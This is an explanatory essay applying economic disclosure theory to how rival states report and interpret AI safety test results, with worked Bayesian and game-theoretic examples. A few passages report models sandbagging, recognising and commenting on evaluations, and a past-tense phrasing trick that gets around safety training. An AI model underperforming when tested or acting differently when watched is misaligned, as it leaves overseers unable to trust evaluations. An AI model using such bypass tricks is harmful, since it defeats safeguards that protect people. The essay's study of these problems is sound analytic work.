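# Strategic disclosure theory and states' AI safety reports

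## What a state's AI safety report is, and how a rival can read it

In an AI safety report, a state tells other governments the results of safety tests on AI systems under its jurisdiction. Competing governments have reasons to slant these reports, and the governments that receive them know it. Strategic disclosure theory, a branch of economics that developed through the study of sellers, firms and their accounts, deals with situations like this, where one party holds information, another has to act on it, and the first chooses how much to reveal.

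Take two rival states, A and B. A company in A has built a new AI system, and A's government has the results of several rounds of tests. B has its own AI programme and must decide how far to restrain it, for example by postponing a large training run. How far B can hold back without undue risk depends partly on how safe A's system is. A sends B a report on how much the system helps someone trying to build a biological weapon, and how well its safeguards hold up when people try to get round them. The report contains nothing about whether the system deceives the people who supervise it.

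B can think of four explanations. A may have run deception tests and got a bad result. A may have got a good result but withheld it because the details would have shown B too much about how the system works. A may never have run the tests, or its testers may have run them and been unable to tell what the results meant. Each explanation calls for a different amount of restraint, but B can't tell from the report which one is true.

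### Three kinds of result

Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to show what a system can do when someone tries to get the most out of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge among the things to test, along with manipulation, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. Some tests are sets of questions, and others are uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the system.

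Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do with the abilities it has. How well a system can lie, for example, may not show how often it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, makes the general point that evidence that a system can complete a task is little guide to when it will attempt it. Most of the tests missing from A's report are tests of propensities, though skill at deceiving counts as a capability too.

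Testers also attack a system's safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop people from using it to do harm, and count how many attacks succeed. Casper and colleagues cite a large competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Some attacks take very little effort. Putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026).

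B learns rather little from one kind of result alone. Strong safeguards, for example, matter a great deal if a system can help design a pathogen, but hardly at all otherwise. They also don't reassure B if it worries that A's own armed forces will switch them off.

An evaluation that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence than one that finds it. If testers get a system to carry out a cyberattack, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, they may not have tried hard enough. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, treat every capability evaluation as a lower bound, because users often keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release. Casper and colleagues likewise hold that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Experiments have also shown models doing worse under evaluation than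 elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and some models can recognise a test. When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's model Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often on being evaluated that Apollo did not regard its own tests as reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it really pursues the aims its developers intended.

This is awkward for A as well as for B, because A's good news is mostly "our testers did not find it". Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof: a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one. In the economic theory, the sender's good news is usually easy to prove, as when a hospital with low mortality publishes its figures. With AI, the favourable claim is often harder to prove than the unfavourable one, so an argument in which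 A "proves" that its system is safe needs some care. A can more plausibly prove the narrower claim that certain testers ran a certain test and got a certain score.

### Who runs the tests, and what a rival can check

Companies hold many of the results because they build and test the systems. Others come from AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and go by various official names. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its deployment. Military and intelligence bodies have their own reasons to test systems they plan to use, and they are the least likely to publish. Treating the state as a single sender is therefore a simplification. A's government may know only what a company chose to hand over, in which case the report omits results that officials never saw.

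How much B can check depends heavily on its access to the system. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), B's scientists can download the model and repeat A's tests. Casper and colleagues give estimates that such open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, so B can do this for many systems but probably not for the ones that worry it most. With a closed commercial model, B may be able to probe the safeguards through the public interface, but it will learn less about the abilities behind them. With a military system, B has only what A shows it and what its own intelligence services find.

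Harack and colleagues doubt that intelligence gathering can fill the gap by itself. Satellite images show the rough size of a data centre but not the computations inside. A government that learns of a violation from a spy or a cyber operation may also have to keep quiet, since an accusation could expose the source.

The subject of the test matters too. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that joint work on evaluating a model's cyber-offensive abilities may require each side to share sensitive information, while joint work on evaluating its tendency to produce false or biased content need not. If the same holds for checking results, B will find it easiest to confirm the findings it cares about least. The general problem is called the transparency-security tradeoff, because information that proves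 compliance can also help a rival militarily. Checking results can create the same problem. Harack and colleagues warn that if A let B run tests of B's own choosing, B could find out whether A's model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learn of a weakness in A's forces.

Even with full access, B needs to know exactly what A did. If A's report left out the version of the system, for example, B could repeat a test faithfully on the wrong system. Casper and colleagues want evaluation reports to document the version, the environment, the task, the methods testers used to draw out the system's abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk.

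Checking may become easier. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on verifiable audits, whose results an outsider can confirm. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make the computations in a few key data centres verifiable enough to be politically workable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense effort. Both proposals would help B establish that a test took place as A described it, but a test's failure to find a capability would still not prove that the capability is absent.

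### Verifiable disclosure and cheap talk

In the theory, A is the sender, who has the information and chooses what to report, and B is the receiver, who acts on the report. Between real rivals, each government usually plays both parts. Verifiable disclosure is a report that the receiver can check, so the sender can withhold a result but cannot falsify it. In their literature survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) similarly count a seller's own statements as disclosure only if someone can independently verify them, which excludes much marketing. Cheap talk is a claim that takes no money or effort to make and that the receiver cannot check when the sender makes it.

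A single safety report can contain both verifiable disclosure and cheap talk. Test scores that B can reproduce on an open model are verifiable disclosure, while a promise that A's armed forces will always keep the system under human supervision is cheap talk when A makes it. Harack and colleagues hold that bare declarations of intent cannot be verified at all, though they grant that such declarations can help to build norms.

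All of this theory comes from economics and accounting, and applying it to states is an extension. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) presents it as a theory of persuasion and disclosure in markets, and Dranove and Jin draw their evidence mainly from healthcare, education and finance. A seller who forges a certificate may have to answer to a court or a regulator, and that threat makes the certificate much more believable. A and B have no such court above them, and they also lack an obvious neutral certifier. An AI safety institute that tests A's systems typically gets its budget from A, much like a bond-rating agency paid by the bond's issuer, an arrangement that Dranove and Jin discuss as a conflict of interest.

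### Updating a belief after an omission

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, and a missing test can be evidence. Suppose that before the report arrives B sees a 30% chance that A's system has a serious deception problem. B also thinks that A would leave out the deception tests 80% of the time if there were a problem, and 20% of the time if there were none, perhaps for reasons of secrecy. (The numbers are invented.) Now picture 100 such cases. In 30 of them the problem exists, and A omits the tests in 24. In the other 70 it does not, and A omits them in 14. That makes 38 omissions, 24 of which hide a problem:

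P(problem | omission) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

B's estimate has roughly doubled. But suppose A is a secretive state that would leave the tests out 60% of the time even with nothing to hide. The same calculation then gives 0.24 / 0.66, or about 36%, so B's estimate hardly changes. How much B should infer from silence depends on how often A would also be silent if it had nothing to hide. Specialists in verification already expect governments to reason this way. Harack and colleagues observe that when a state refuses a reasonable test, others may treat the refusal as a sign of non-compliance.

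B cannot look up the 80% and the 20%, because A chooses what to omit with B's reaction in mind. If B starts to punish every omission heavily, an A with a clean result has more reason to publish it, so the 20% falls and B's estimate is out of date. Economists deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, in which each side's behaviour is best for it given the other's, and beliefs fit that behaviour. Here B's percentages would have to match the rates at which A really omits the tests, and A could not do better by changing its policy, given how B responds. Two governments with little experience of each other's reports may not be close to such an equilibrium.

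### A running example

In a simplified version of the case, let x be A's safety score, from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). B initially considers every value equally likely. A knows x exactly and can either report it with proof or report nothing. B then makes a concession c, the amount of restraint it accepts, equal to its estimate of x given what A has reported. A wants c to be as large as possible, whatever x is.

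Setting the concession c equal to the estimate has a standard justification. If B's loss is (c − x)², B loses both by restraining itself too much opposite an unsafe rival and by missing a bargain with a safe one. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to c is 2(c − E[x]), where E[x] is B's average estimate of x. This is zero when c = E[x], so that is B's best choice.

If A could not report anything, B would concede 1/2, the average over the whole range. If A proves that x = 0.8, B concedes 0.8. B may also learn only that x lies within a narrower range. If B learns that x is below 0.6, for example, it uses Bayes' rule to exclude everything above 0.6 and treats the remaining values as equally likely, so its estimate is the midpoint, 0.3. In general, if B knows only that x lies between a and b, then c = (a + b)/2.

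A and B have a conflict of interest. If A's score is 0.2, A gets 0.2 by proving it, but would get 0.5 by staying silent if B inferred nothing from the silence. The unraveling argument explains why B should be suspicious of silence, and how that suspicion pushes every sender but the worst to disclose.

Several of these assumptions are too strong for real governments, and later sections drop them:

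- B knows that A holds a result. In practice B may have no idea which tests A ran.
- A gets x for free and cannot avoid knowing it. A government can decline to run a test so as to have no result to report or to hide.
- Reporting costs A nothing. Proof of safety may also give away military information.
- A cannot lie about x. Many claims are beyond checking at the time, although the truth may come out afterwards.
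- B is the only reader. Allies and A's own public read the report as well.
- B draws the correct inference from silence. That is a claim about people, and experiments can test it.

The scores are spread evenly only to keep the arithmetic simple. Using a single score is a more serious simplification. Dranove and Jin list a single, well-defined dimension of quality among the often strong assumptions behind the basic result for sellers. A safety report has at least three dimensions, one for each kind of test. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open research problem to determine when a model's capabilities pose an unacceptable risk in a given use. A scale that weighed a biological-weapons result against a deception result would be even harder to devise, and two rivals would have to agree on it.

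## The unraveling argument and the conditions it needs

In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom independently showed that a seller who can prove the quality of a product and cannot lie about it will end up revealing that quality, however poor it is. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) studies a monopolist who deals with each customer only once, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a salesman on commission who has several pieces of data about his product and may withhold any of them. Grossman's result generalises an earlier one about takeover bids, from *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980).

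Grossman concluded that governments do not need to force sellers to disclose when disclosure costs nothing. The result is attractive for AI safety reports because nobody can force A or B to report anything. But the argument requires conditions that states may not meet.

### Five grades of safety

Suppose A's system has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and B considers all five grades equally likely. A knows the grade and can either prove it or stay silent. As before, B's concession equals its estimate of the grade.

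If B inferred nothing from silence, it would treat a silent A as average and concede 3. An A with a grade of 4 or 5 would then do better by proving it. B can work this out for itself, so it knows that a silent A must have a grade of 1, 2 or 3, and it lowers its estimate to 2. That gives an A with a grade of 3 a reason to speak up, and so on:

| Grades that silence could mean | What silence is worth | Grades that gain by disclosing |
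|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Only an A with grade 1 stays silent, and it gets the same concession whether it speaks or not. All of this reasoning can happen before A sends any report. Grossman stresses that the customers in his model need no experience of the seller, because they only have to ask what kind of seller would gain by saying nothing. The argument can therefore apply to A and B even though they have little history of exchanging reports.

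The equal odds don't matter much either. Suppose B starts out trusting A and assigns a 90% chance to grade 5 and 2.5% to each of the other grades. Silence is at first worth 4.75, so A gains by disclosing only if it has grade 5. Once B knows that a silent A does not have a 5, silence is worth 2.5, so an A with grade 3 or 4 also discloses. Silence is then worth 1.5, so an A with grade 2 discloses too, and B concludes, as before, that a silent A has grade 1.

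With a continuous score, the steps get smaller and never end. Jiang, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, works through a case with the same numbers as the running example, where silence is worth 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. A shortcut is to suppose that A stays silent whenever x is below some cutoff x\*. Silence is then worth x\*/2, the midpoint of the silent range. An A exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between proving its score and staying silent, so x\* = x\*/2, which is possible only if x\* = 0.

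Milgrom's proof, restated here for A and B, does not proceed step by step. A can always prove x and get x, so it never accepts less, which means c ≥ x in every case. But B's estimates are right on average, so the average of c equals the average of x. Since c is never below x and the averages are equal, c must equal x every time (leaving aside cases with zero probability), and B learns everything it needs to know.

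Unraveling also makes a missing test stronger evidence of a problem. In the earlier calculation, an omission raised the probability B assigns to a deception problem to 63%. If every A with a clean result publishes it, the 20% chance of an innocent omission falls to zero. The same formula then gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0) = 1, so an omission makes B certain that there is a deception problem.

A doesn't gain on average from being able to disclose. If it could never report, it would always get 1/2. With full disclosure it gets x, which also averages 1/2 but varies, so a government that dislikes risk would prefer the certain 1/2. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) make this point in *From Design to Disclosure* with almost the same example, in which the sender would be best off if the receiver learned nothing, yet full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome. A might like to promise, before any tests,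 that it will never publish the results, but it will want to break that promise if it then scores 0.9.

### Vague but true reports

A has more options than proof or silence. Grossman and Milgrom both let the seller report any range that contains the truth, so silence is the widest possible range. Grossman's example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, customers conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Customers read every vague report at its lowest value, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, so the seller may as well give the exact number.

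B has reason to treat ranges in the same way. If A proves only that x lies between 0.6 and 0.9, B should assume that x is 0.6, not the midpoint of 0.75. A chose the range, and if x were 0.7, A could have proved "between 0.7 and 0.9" instead. The midpoint would be right if the range had come from B's own intelligence service, which would have no reason to pick a flattering one. Likewise, if A will say only that a model stays below a danger threshold, B should assume that it stays just below.

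This can be unfair to A. Tests are imprecise, and A's own scientists may know only that the score is between 0.6 and 0.9. In that case A is hiding nothing, and if B knew this, it would go back to assuming the midpoint.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. Suppose A has run ten comparable tests and B has time to review only three. In the equilibrium he describes, A would report its three best scores, and B would assume that the other seven are no better than the lowest of those three. B can infer this only if it knows that A ran ten tests. It then isn't fooled, but it still doesn't find out how low the other seven scores are.

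### Do rival states meet the conditions?

For the argument to work, B must know that A holds a result. A must be able to prove the result, lose nothing by disclosing it, and always want B's estimate to be higher. B must also draw the right inference from A's silence.

B's knowledge of what A holds is the condition that fails most plainly. In Milgrom's model the buyer can check each piece of data and also the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom admits is an extreme assumption. Even an honest A could show B fifty test results and have no way to prove that there was no fifty-first. B also has to know what to ask about. Grossman concedes in a footnote that his theorem suits a few specific facts that a buyer can ask about, and that a house has too many possible defects for a buyer to list. If A's researchers discover a kind of failure that B has never heard of, B won't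 notice that the report leaves it out. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a further problem, in which a seller's test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller can keep quiet about a bad result, and buyers can't tell his silence from that of a seller who learned nothing.

A can prove some results, such as scores on an open model, but not others. Grossman rules out lies partly because he studies what sellers do when the law forbids lying, and partly because a seller whose claims are free to check would guarantee them. Customers would treat a claim without a guarantee as silence. B could do the same with any score that A won't let it check, but this would penalize A if it had a good score and no safe way to show it.

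Grossman also proposes warranties as a remedy when nobody can prove quality. A lawyer can't easily demonstrate his skill, but he can agree to a much smaller fee if he loses. Customers then assume the worst of any seller who offers less than a full warranty. A state could in principle accept a penalty if its system later caused harm, but B would need some way to collect it.

Grossman says his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. Disclosure about a military system may be very costly because of the transparency-security tradeoff. Explaining a result can also be costly. Grossman's example is a doctor who would have to give a patient years of medical training before the patient could appreciate the doctor's research on ulcers. A government without its own skilled AI testers would have much the same difficulty understanding an AI safety report.

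A probably does want a higher estimate of its safety in most cases. Capability results are a different matter.

The inference requires B's analysts to follow A's reasoning through several steps, and experiments can show whether people manage that. B has to suspect what A leaves out while still believing what A has proved, so distrust alone is not enough. Milgrom notes that his game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report, the salesman makes only empty ones, and neither can gain by changing his behaviour alone. He considers this unnatural, since a buyer would be foolish to ignore precise information, and he excludes it by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report he might receive. It seems less far-fetched between rival governments. If B's leaders dismiss whatever A publishes, A has little reason to publish anything precise, so B's leaders never receive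 a proof they would be foolish to ignore.

### When a higher estimate is not always better

A very good safety grade can suggest a weak system. A might want B to believe that A is careful, but also that A's AI is powerful. As a simple case, suppose A wants B's estimate to be exactly 3, whatever the truth is.

Full disclosure is still an equilibrium. If A gives a range, B can assume whichever grade in it is farthest from 3, and then A gains nothing by being vague. But there is now another equilibrium, in which A reports "1 or 5" when its grade is 1 or 5, and "2 or 4" when its grade is 2 or 4. B's estimate is 3 each time, which is what A wants. B can't improve on that estimate by being suspicious, because A sends the same report for either grade in the pair.

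Economists' general condition for scepticism to support full disclosure is that every report A could make has a "worst-case type". This is a case covered by the report that A would never want B to believe if one of the other covered cases were true. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models it is the lowest quality in the range. When every report has such a type, B can answer a vague report by assuming it, which makes full disclosure one possible equilibrium. Ali and colleagues take the condition from two earlier papers on when an unraveling equilibrium exists. Seidmann and Winter's *Strategic Information Transmission with Verifiable Messages* (1997) covers one sender and one receiver. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet's *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (2014) covers a group of players who share evidence and then all act, which is closer to the situation of several rival states.

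Sometimes there is no worst-case type. Ali and colleagues construct a game in which each of two types of sender wants to pass for the other, and states could be in that position. If A has weak military AI, it may want B to think it strong, to deter an attack. If A has strong military AI, it may want B to think it weak, so that B doesn't speed up its own programme. In their game, the strong sender gets 1/2 if the receiver knows the truth and 1 if the receiver thinks it weak, while the weak sender gets 0 if the receiver knows the truth and 1/2 if the receiver thinks it strong. If B reads silence as weakness, a strong A will stay silent, and if B reads it as strength, a weak A will. Whatever B assumes, one type gains from silence, so full disclosure can't be an equilibrium.

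A safety report covers both capabilities and safeguards, so both patterns could appear in the same document. A may want to prove that its safeguards hold, but want just as much to keep B uncertain about the capabilities they guard.

### When the receiver sets the terms

In the running example, B matches its concession to A's score, so good news always benefits A. In a negotiation, B could instead use what it learns to demand better terms. Ali and colleagues study negotiations in which the receiver hears the sender's report and then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a shopper proves to a monopolist that she would pay up to $100 for a coat, he charges her $100, so she gains nothing from the disclosure.

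In another of their examples, one side proposes a policy and the other can veto it. Suppose B is behind in AI and wants as much joint restraint as it can get. A's ideal level of restraint is t, which depends on its test results, because a government frightened by its own system will want more restraint. If A refuses B's proposal, there is no restraint. A dislikes too much restraint as much as too little, so it will accept anything up to 2t. If A proves that t = 0.9, B proposes 1.8, which is 0.9 away from A's ideal, as far as no agreement would be.

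Suppose A says nothing, and B knows only that t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that A accepts a proposal p is 1 − p/2. If B values restraint in proportion to its level, it maximises p(1 − p/2) by proposing p = 1. An A with t = 0.9 is very happy with this. So an A with alarming results gains by keeping quiet, because B then doesn't know how badly A wants a deal.

But if A stays completely silent, it rejects the proposal whenever t is below 1/2, so half of the negotiations fail. Both sides can do better if A proves only whether t is above or below 1/2. If t is above 1/2, B proposes 1 and A accepts. If t is below 1/2, B's best proposal is 1/2, which A accepts whenever t is at least 1/4. The failure rate falls from a half to a quarter without making either side worse off.

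Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, find the same pattern in trade. When an informed buyer faces a seller with market power, the buyer does best to reveal part of what it knows, and both sides end up better off than if the buyer had stayed silent. They explain that the 1981 results don't carry over because in those models the informed party either sets the price or deals with traders who take the price as given, so it cares only about the average of the other side's beliefs. They suggest this may help explain why credit rating agencies such as Moody's publish coarse grades when the issuer pays but continuous scores when investors do.

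Ali and colleagues prove more broadly that almost any outcome the sender could get by committing in advance to a rule about what the receiver will learn can also arise in equilibrium without commitment. Their proof assumes that the sender never gains by revealing everything, that every report has a worst-case type, and that certain continuity conditions hold. The possible outcomes range from full disclosure to complete concealment. Glode and colleagues predict more narrowly that disclosure will be partial and no worthwhile trade will be lost, but they rely on extra restrictions to exclude other equilibria.

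B doesn't need all the bargaining power for this to matter. Ali and colleagues show that in the pricing example their assumption still holds if the informed side sometimes makes the offer. It would fail if disclosure benefited A outside the bargain, for instance if B responded to good results with restraint whether or not the two signed anything. How B interprets A's silence should therefore depend on how A expects B to use the results. Silence is a bad sign if A expects B to match its own restraint to A's safety, but if A expects B to use the results to set a treaty's terms, A has a reason to stay vague even when it has no failed test to hide.

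## When the rival does not know what was tested

If B isn't sure that A holds a result, unraveling stops early, because A can hide a bad result and appear never to have run the test. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) kept the other assumptions of the unraveling argument and worked out how much bad news a firm's manager can hide this way.

### How far doubt excuses silence

Suppose that with probability p, A has a test result. Otherwise it has none and must stay silent, because it can't prove that it never ran a test.

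If p = 0.5, A discloses any score above 1/2, as in the original argument, and B lowers its estimate of a silent A. The estimate falls only to about 0.417, rather than 1/4, because A may well have no result, in which case its expected score is still 1/2. A then also discloses scores between 0.417 and 0.5, which lowers B's estimate to about 0.414, where it stays.

To find the stopping point for any p, suppose again that an A with a result stays silent whenever x is below a cutoff x\*. Silence can then arise in two ways. With probability 1 − p, A has no result, and its expected score is 1/2. With probability p·x\*, A has a result below the cutoff, and its expected score is x\*/2. B's estimate is the weighted average of the two, and an A exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent:

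x\* = [(1 − p)/2 + p·x\*²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x\*]

Multiplying out gives p·x\*² + 2(1 − p)x\* − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is

x\* = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p).

If p = 1, then s = 0 and the cutoff is 0, which is full unraveling. For lower values of p, A can hide a good deal:

| Chance p that A holds a result | Cutoff x\*, which is also the value of silence | Chance that a silent A has no result | Chance that a silent A has a serious problem |
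|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 93% |

In the last column, a serious problem is any score below 0.3, so B puts the chance of one at 30% before the report arrives. The chance of an innocent omission now follows from p and A's incentives, whereas in the earlier Bayes' rule example it was an invented number.

Jiang (2023), in *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, describes investors as giving a silent firm some "benefit of doubt", which managers with bad news then exploit. This hurts an A that really has no result. At p = 0.5 it gets 0.41 instead of the 0.5 it would get if B knew the truth. B's estimates are still right on average, so the concealers' total gains equal the total losses of those with no result.

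Even a small doubt about whether A holds a result lets A hide a much larger share of scores. When B is 99% sure that A holds one, A hides the worst 9%. If B became 99.99% sure, its doubt would shrink a hundredfold, but the cutoff would fall only to about 0.01, roughly a ninth of what it was.

There is also a limit to how suspicious B should be. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford slides by Smith, cites a finding by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that no disclosure policy could produce a lower value for silence than the equilibrium one. So if p is 0.5, no pattern of concealment could justify an estimate below 0.41. An analyst in B who wants to go lower has to argue that A is more likely to hold a result, or that B's initial estimate of A's system was too high.

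B's trust affects what A hides. Suppose B is already confident that x lies between 0.5 and 1. With p = 0.5, the cutoff rises to 0.71, so A hides a score of 0.6 that it would have published to a less trusting B. Smith proves that a better reputation never lowers the cutoff, but it need not make disclosure rarer. In this example, when A has a result, it hides it 41% of the time at either level of trust. Smith shows that reputation also leaves the rate unchanged when scores follow a bell curve. B therefore has no reason to expect states with good safety reputations to publish more often.

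### Which tests fit the model

Smith thinks the model suits drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict, better than it suits earnings forecasts. He asks how a firm could lack useful information about its own earnings. Some AI safety tests probably resemble drug trials and others earnings forecasts, so B needs a separate p for each kind of test. A government with a leading AI company almost certainly has some idea whether its best system helps people build biological weapons, so p should be close to 1 and the government's silence should count heavily against it. Tests for deception are harder to interpret, so A may more plausibly have nothing it could report.

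The "uninformed" A can also be a party that has information. Smith notes that the same mathematics applies to a manager who has information but can't credibly convey it, or who doesn't care about the share price. It would also apply to a state with a secrecy rule that covers every test of a military system, if the state applies the rule whatever the result.

Jiang predicts that managers will disclose more bad news as the earnings announcement approaches, because investors become surer that the managers know something. Jiang also predicts that they will disclose more of it after bad news from elsewhere, such as from other firms in the industry. In the running example, suppose a third state reports a flaw in a system much like A's, and B now believes that x lies between 0 and 0.6. With p = 0.5, the value of silence falls from 0.41 to 0.25. If A's score is 0.35, A would have hidden it before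 but now does better to publish it.

Smith cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that models of this kind cannot explain how often managers volunteer unfavourable forecasts. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. Governments may want that reputation too, but a rival can't sue them, so the theory may fit governments better than it fits managers.

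### The best results out of many

In Dye's model, B can trust A completely once A discloses, because A knows either the exact score or nothing. But a real safety report would cover only some tests. Jiang also presents a 1994 model by Shin in which the manager knows part of the truth, and it is easy to apply to the five grades of safety. Suppose each grade has a test, and a system passes the test for grade 3 if its grade is 3 or higher. A may have run only some of these tests. In the equilibrium Shin describes, A reports the tests its system passed and hides those it failed.

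Say A reports a pass on the grade 3 test and nothing about grades 4 and 5. If B assumed that A had not run the harder tests, it would consider grades 3, 4 and 5 equally likely and estimate 4. If A might have run them, B should give the higher grades less weight, because A would have reported a pass. If A runs each test half the time, the weights for grades 3, 4 and 5 should be 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and B's estimate drops to about 3.6. If A runs each test 90% of the time, the estimate is about 3.1. When B is certain that A runs them all, it estimates exactly 3, as Grossman's customers do when they take "at least six apples" to mean six.

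Unlike the tests in Shin's model, real tests sometimes give wrong answers, so an unsafe system will pass some by luck. This gives A another way to mislead, by reporting only the passes. In Milgrom's model, the seller shows the k best of his N pieces of data, and the buyer knows N. Milgrom thought it would be promising to make N a random number that the buyer can't verify, but did not pursue the idea.

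The number of tests can matter more than the number of passes. Suppose a safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, and the results are independent. A reports its best results, and B compares how likely each kind of system would be to produce the report:

| What A reports | Tests A ran | Odds that the report gives in favour of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
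| One pass | 10 | 1.001 to 1 |
| Three passes | 3 | 5.8 to 1 |
| Three passes | 10 | 1.06 to 1 |

If A runs one test and the system passes, the odds that the system is safe are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. But if A runs ten tests, an unsafe system fails all of them only once in 1,024 attempts, so A can nearly always find one pass to show, and B learns almost nothing from it. Three passes out of three give odds of 0.729/0.125, or 5.8, but an unsafe system passes at least three tests out of ten about 95% of the time.

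A full report would help A much more, even if it included a failure. If A ran ten tests and reported nine passes and one failure, the odds in favour of "safe" would be about 40 to 1.

This assumes that B knows how many tests A ran. If B thinks three and ten tests are equally likely, three passes give odds of about 1.6 to 1. An honest A that ran three tests and passed them all therefore loses most of the credit it deserves, because it can't show that there were no others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies this situation. The sender can run a random number of extra experiments, and the receiver sees neither how many there were nor what the undisclosed ones found. The figure of 5.8 corresponds to that paper's "naive belief", which the receiver would hold if it thought the sender had disclosed everything.

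Assuming that test results are independent often overstates how much A can gain by cherry-picking. If ten tests all measure the same weakness in much the same way, a system that fails one will tend to fail the rest, so A gains little from being able to choose among them. On the other hand, A can produce passes by testing badly, and a half-hearted test may look just like a thorough one in a table of results.

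### How much choice to allow

If B could name the test in advance, one pass would be worth 1.8 to 1 again. Fishman and Hagerty (1990) show in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* that limiting an informed party's choice of what to disclose can sometimes make its disclosures more informative and so improve decisions.

However, B can sometimes judge more accurately when A has some choice over which results to show. Suppose the tests are so hard that a safe system passes only half the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time. If A takes one test and B believes the system is safe only if it passes, B will misjudge half of the safe systems and a tenth of the unsafe ones, for an average error of 30% if the two kinds are equally common. If A may show the best of three results, a safe system has no pass to show only one time in eight, while an unsafe one has a pass 27% of the time,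 and the average error falls to 20%. With the best of ten, it rises to 33%, because most unsafe systems also pass at least once.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, explain the pattern by two opposing effects. A larger pool of evidence helps an unsafe sender imitate a safe one, but it also makes a poor report more damning, since a sender with so much to choose from should have found something better. They measure informativeness as the correlation between the truth and the receiver's action. In the version of the model they tested in the laboratory, the predicted correlation for a sender who can show three pieces of evidence is 0.70 with three to choose from, 0.85 with ten and 0.24 with fifty. They prove that for any fixed number of disclosed results, the correlation eventually falls to zero as the pool grows. In a simple case with one disclosed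 result, they find that their main predictions still hold when the receiver doesn't know the size of the pool.

This is discouraging for AI, because many safety tests are sets of questions that a computer can run thousands of times with small changes. A short list of good results from such a pool is very weak evidence. A longer list is better evidence, but A can adapt to that too. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, a 2022 paper, concludes that the sender does nearly best by choosing a state to claim, possibly better than the true one, and then supplying a large body of evidence with the mix of results that state would produce. In the example above, an A that has run 100 tests on an unsafe system will have about 50 passes and 50 failures. It can publish 45 passes and 5 failures, the mix B would expect from a safe system after 50 tests, so a few admitted failures don't show that A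 has been candid.

Better tests are a partial remedy. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that the damage is smaller when the most informative outcomes clearly separate the possible states of the world. If an unsafe system passed a test only 1% of the time, even one pass selected from ten attempts would favour "safe" by about 10 to 1.

### Gambling on a good result

The chance to hide failures can also affect what A builds. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study an agent who chooses a project that the observer can't see. The agent may later obtain proof of how it turned out, which they can show or hide. In the paper's example, one project yields 4 for certain, while the other yields 0 or 6 with equal probability, averaging 3. For A, these could be a cautious training method with a predictable safety score and an experimental one that might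 turn out very well or very badly.

Suppose A will obtain proof one time in four, and cares only about B's estimate. If B expects the cautious method, it assumes 4 when A is silent. If A secretly switches to the experimental method, it gets 6 when the method works and it can prove this, and 4 otherwise, even if the method fails. That averages 4.25, more than the 4 it would get from caution, so B can't keep expecting caution. Once B expects the gamble, it assumes only about 2.57 when A is silent. The cautious method would now give A 2.93 on average, and the gamble gives it 3, so A gambles. A would get 4 if it could commit itself to the cautious method. In the general model, the agent can lose up to half of its best available payoff.

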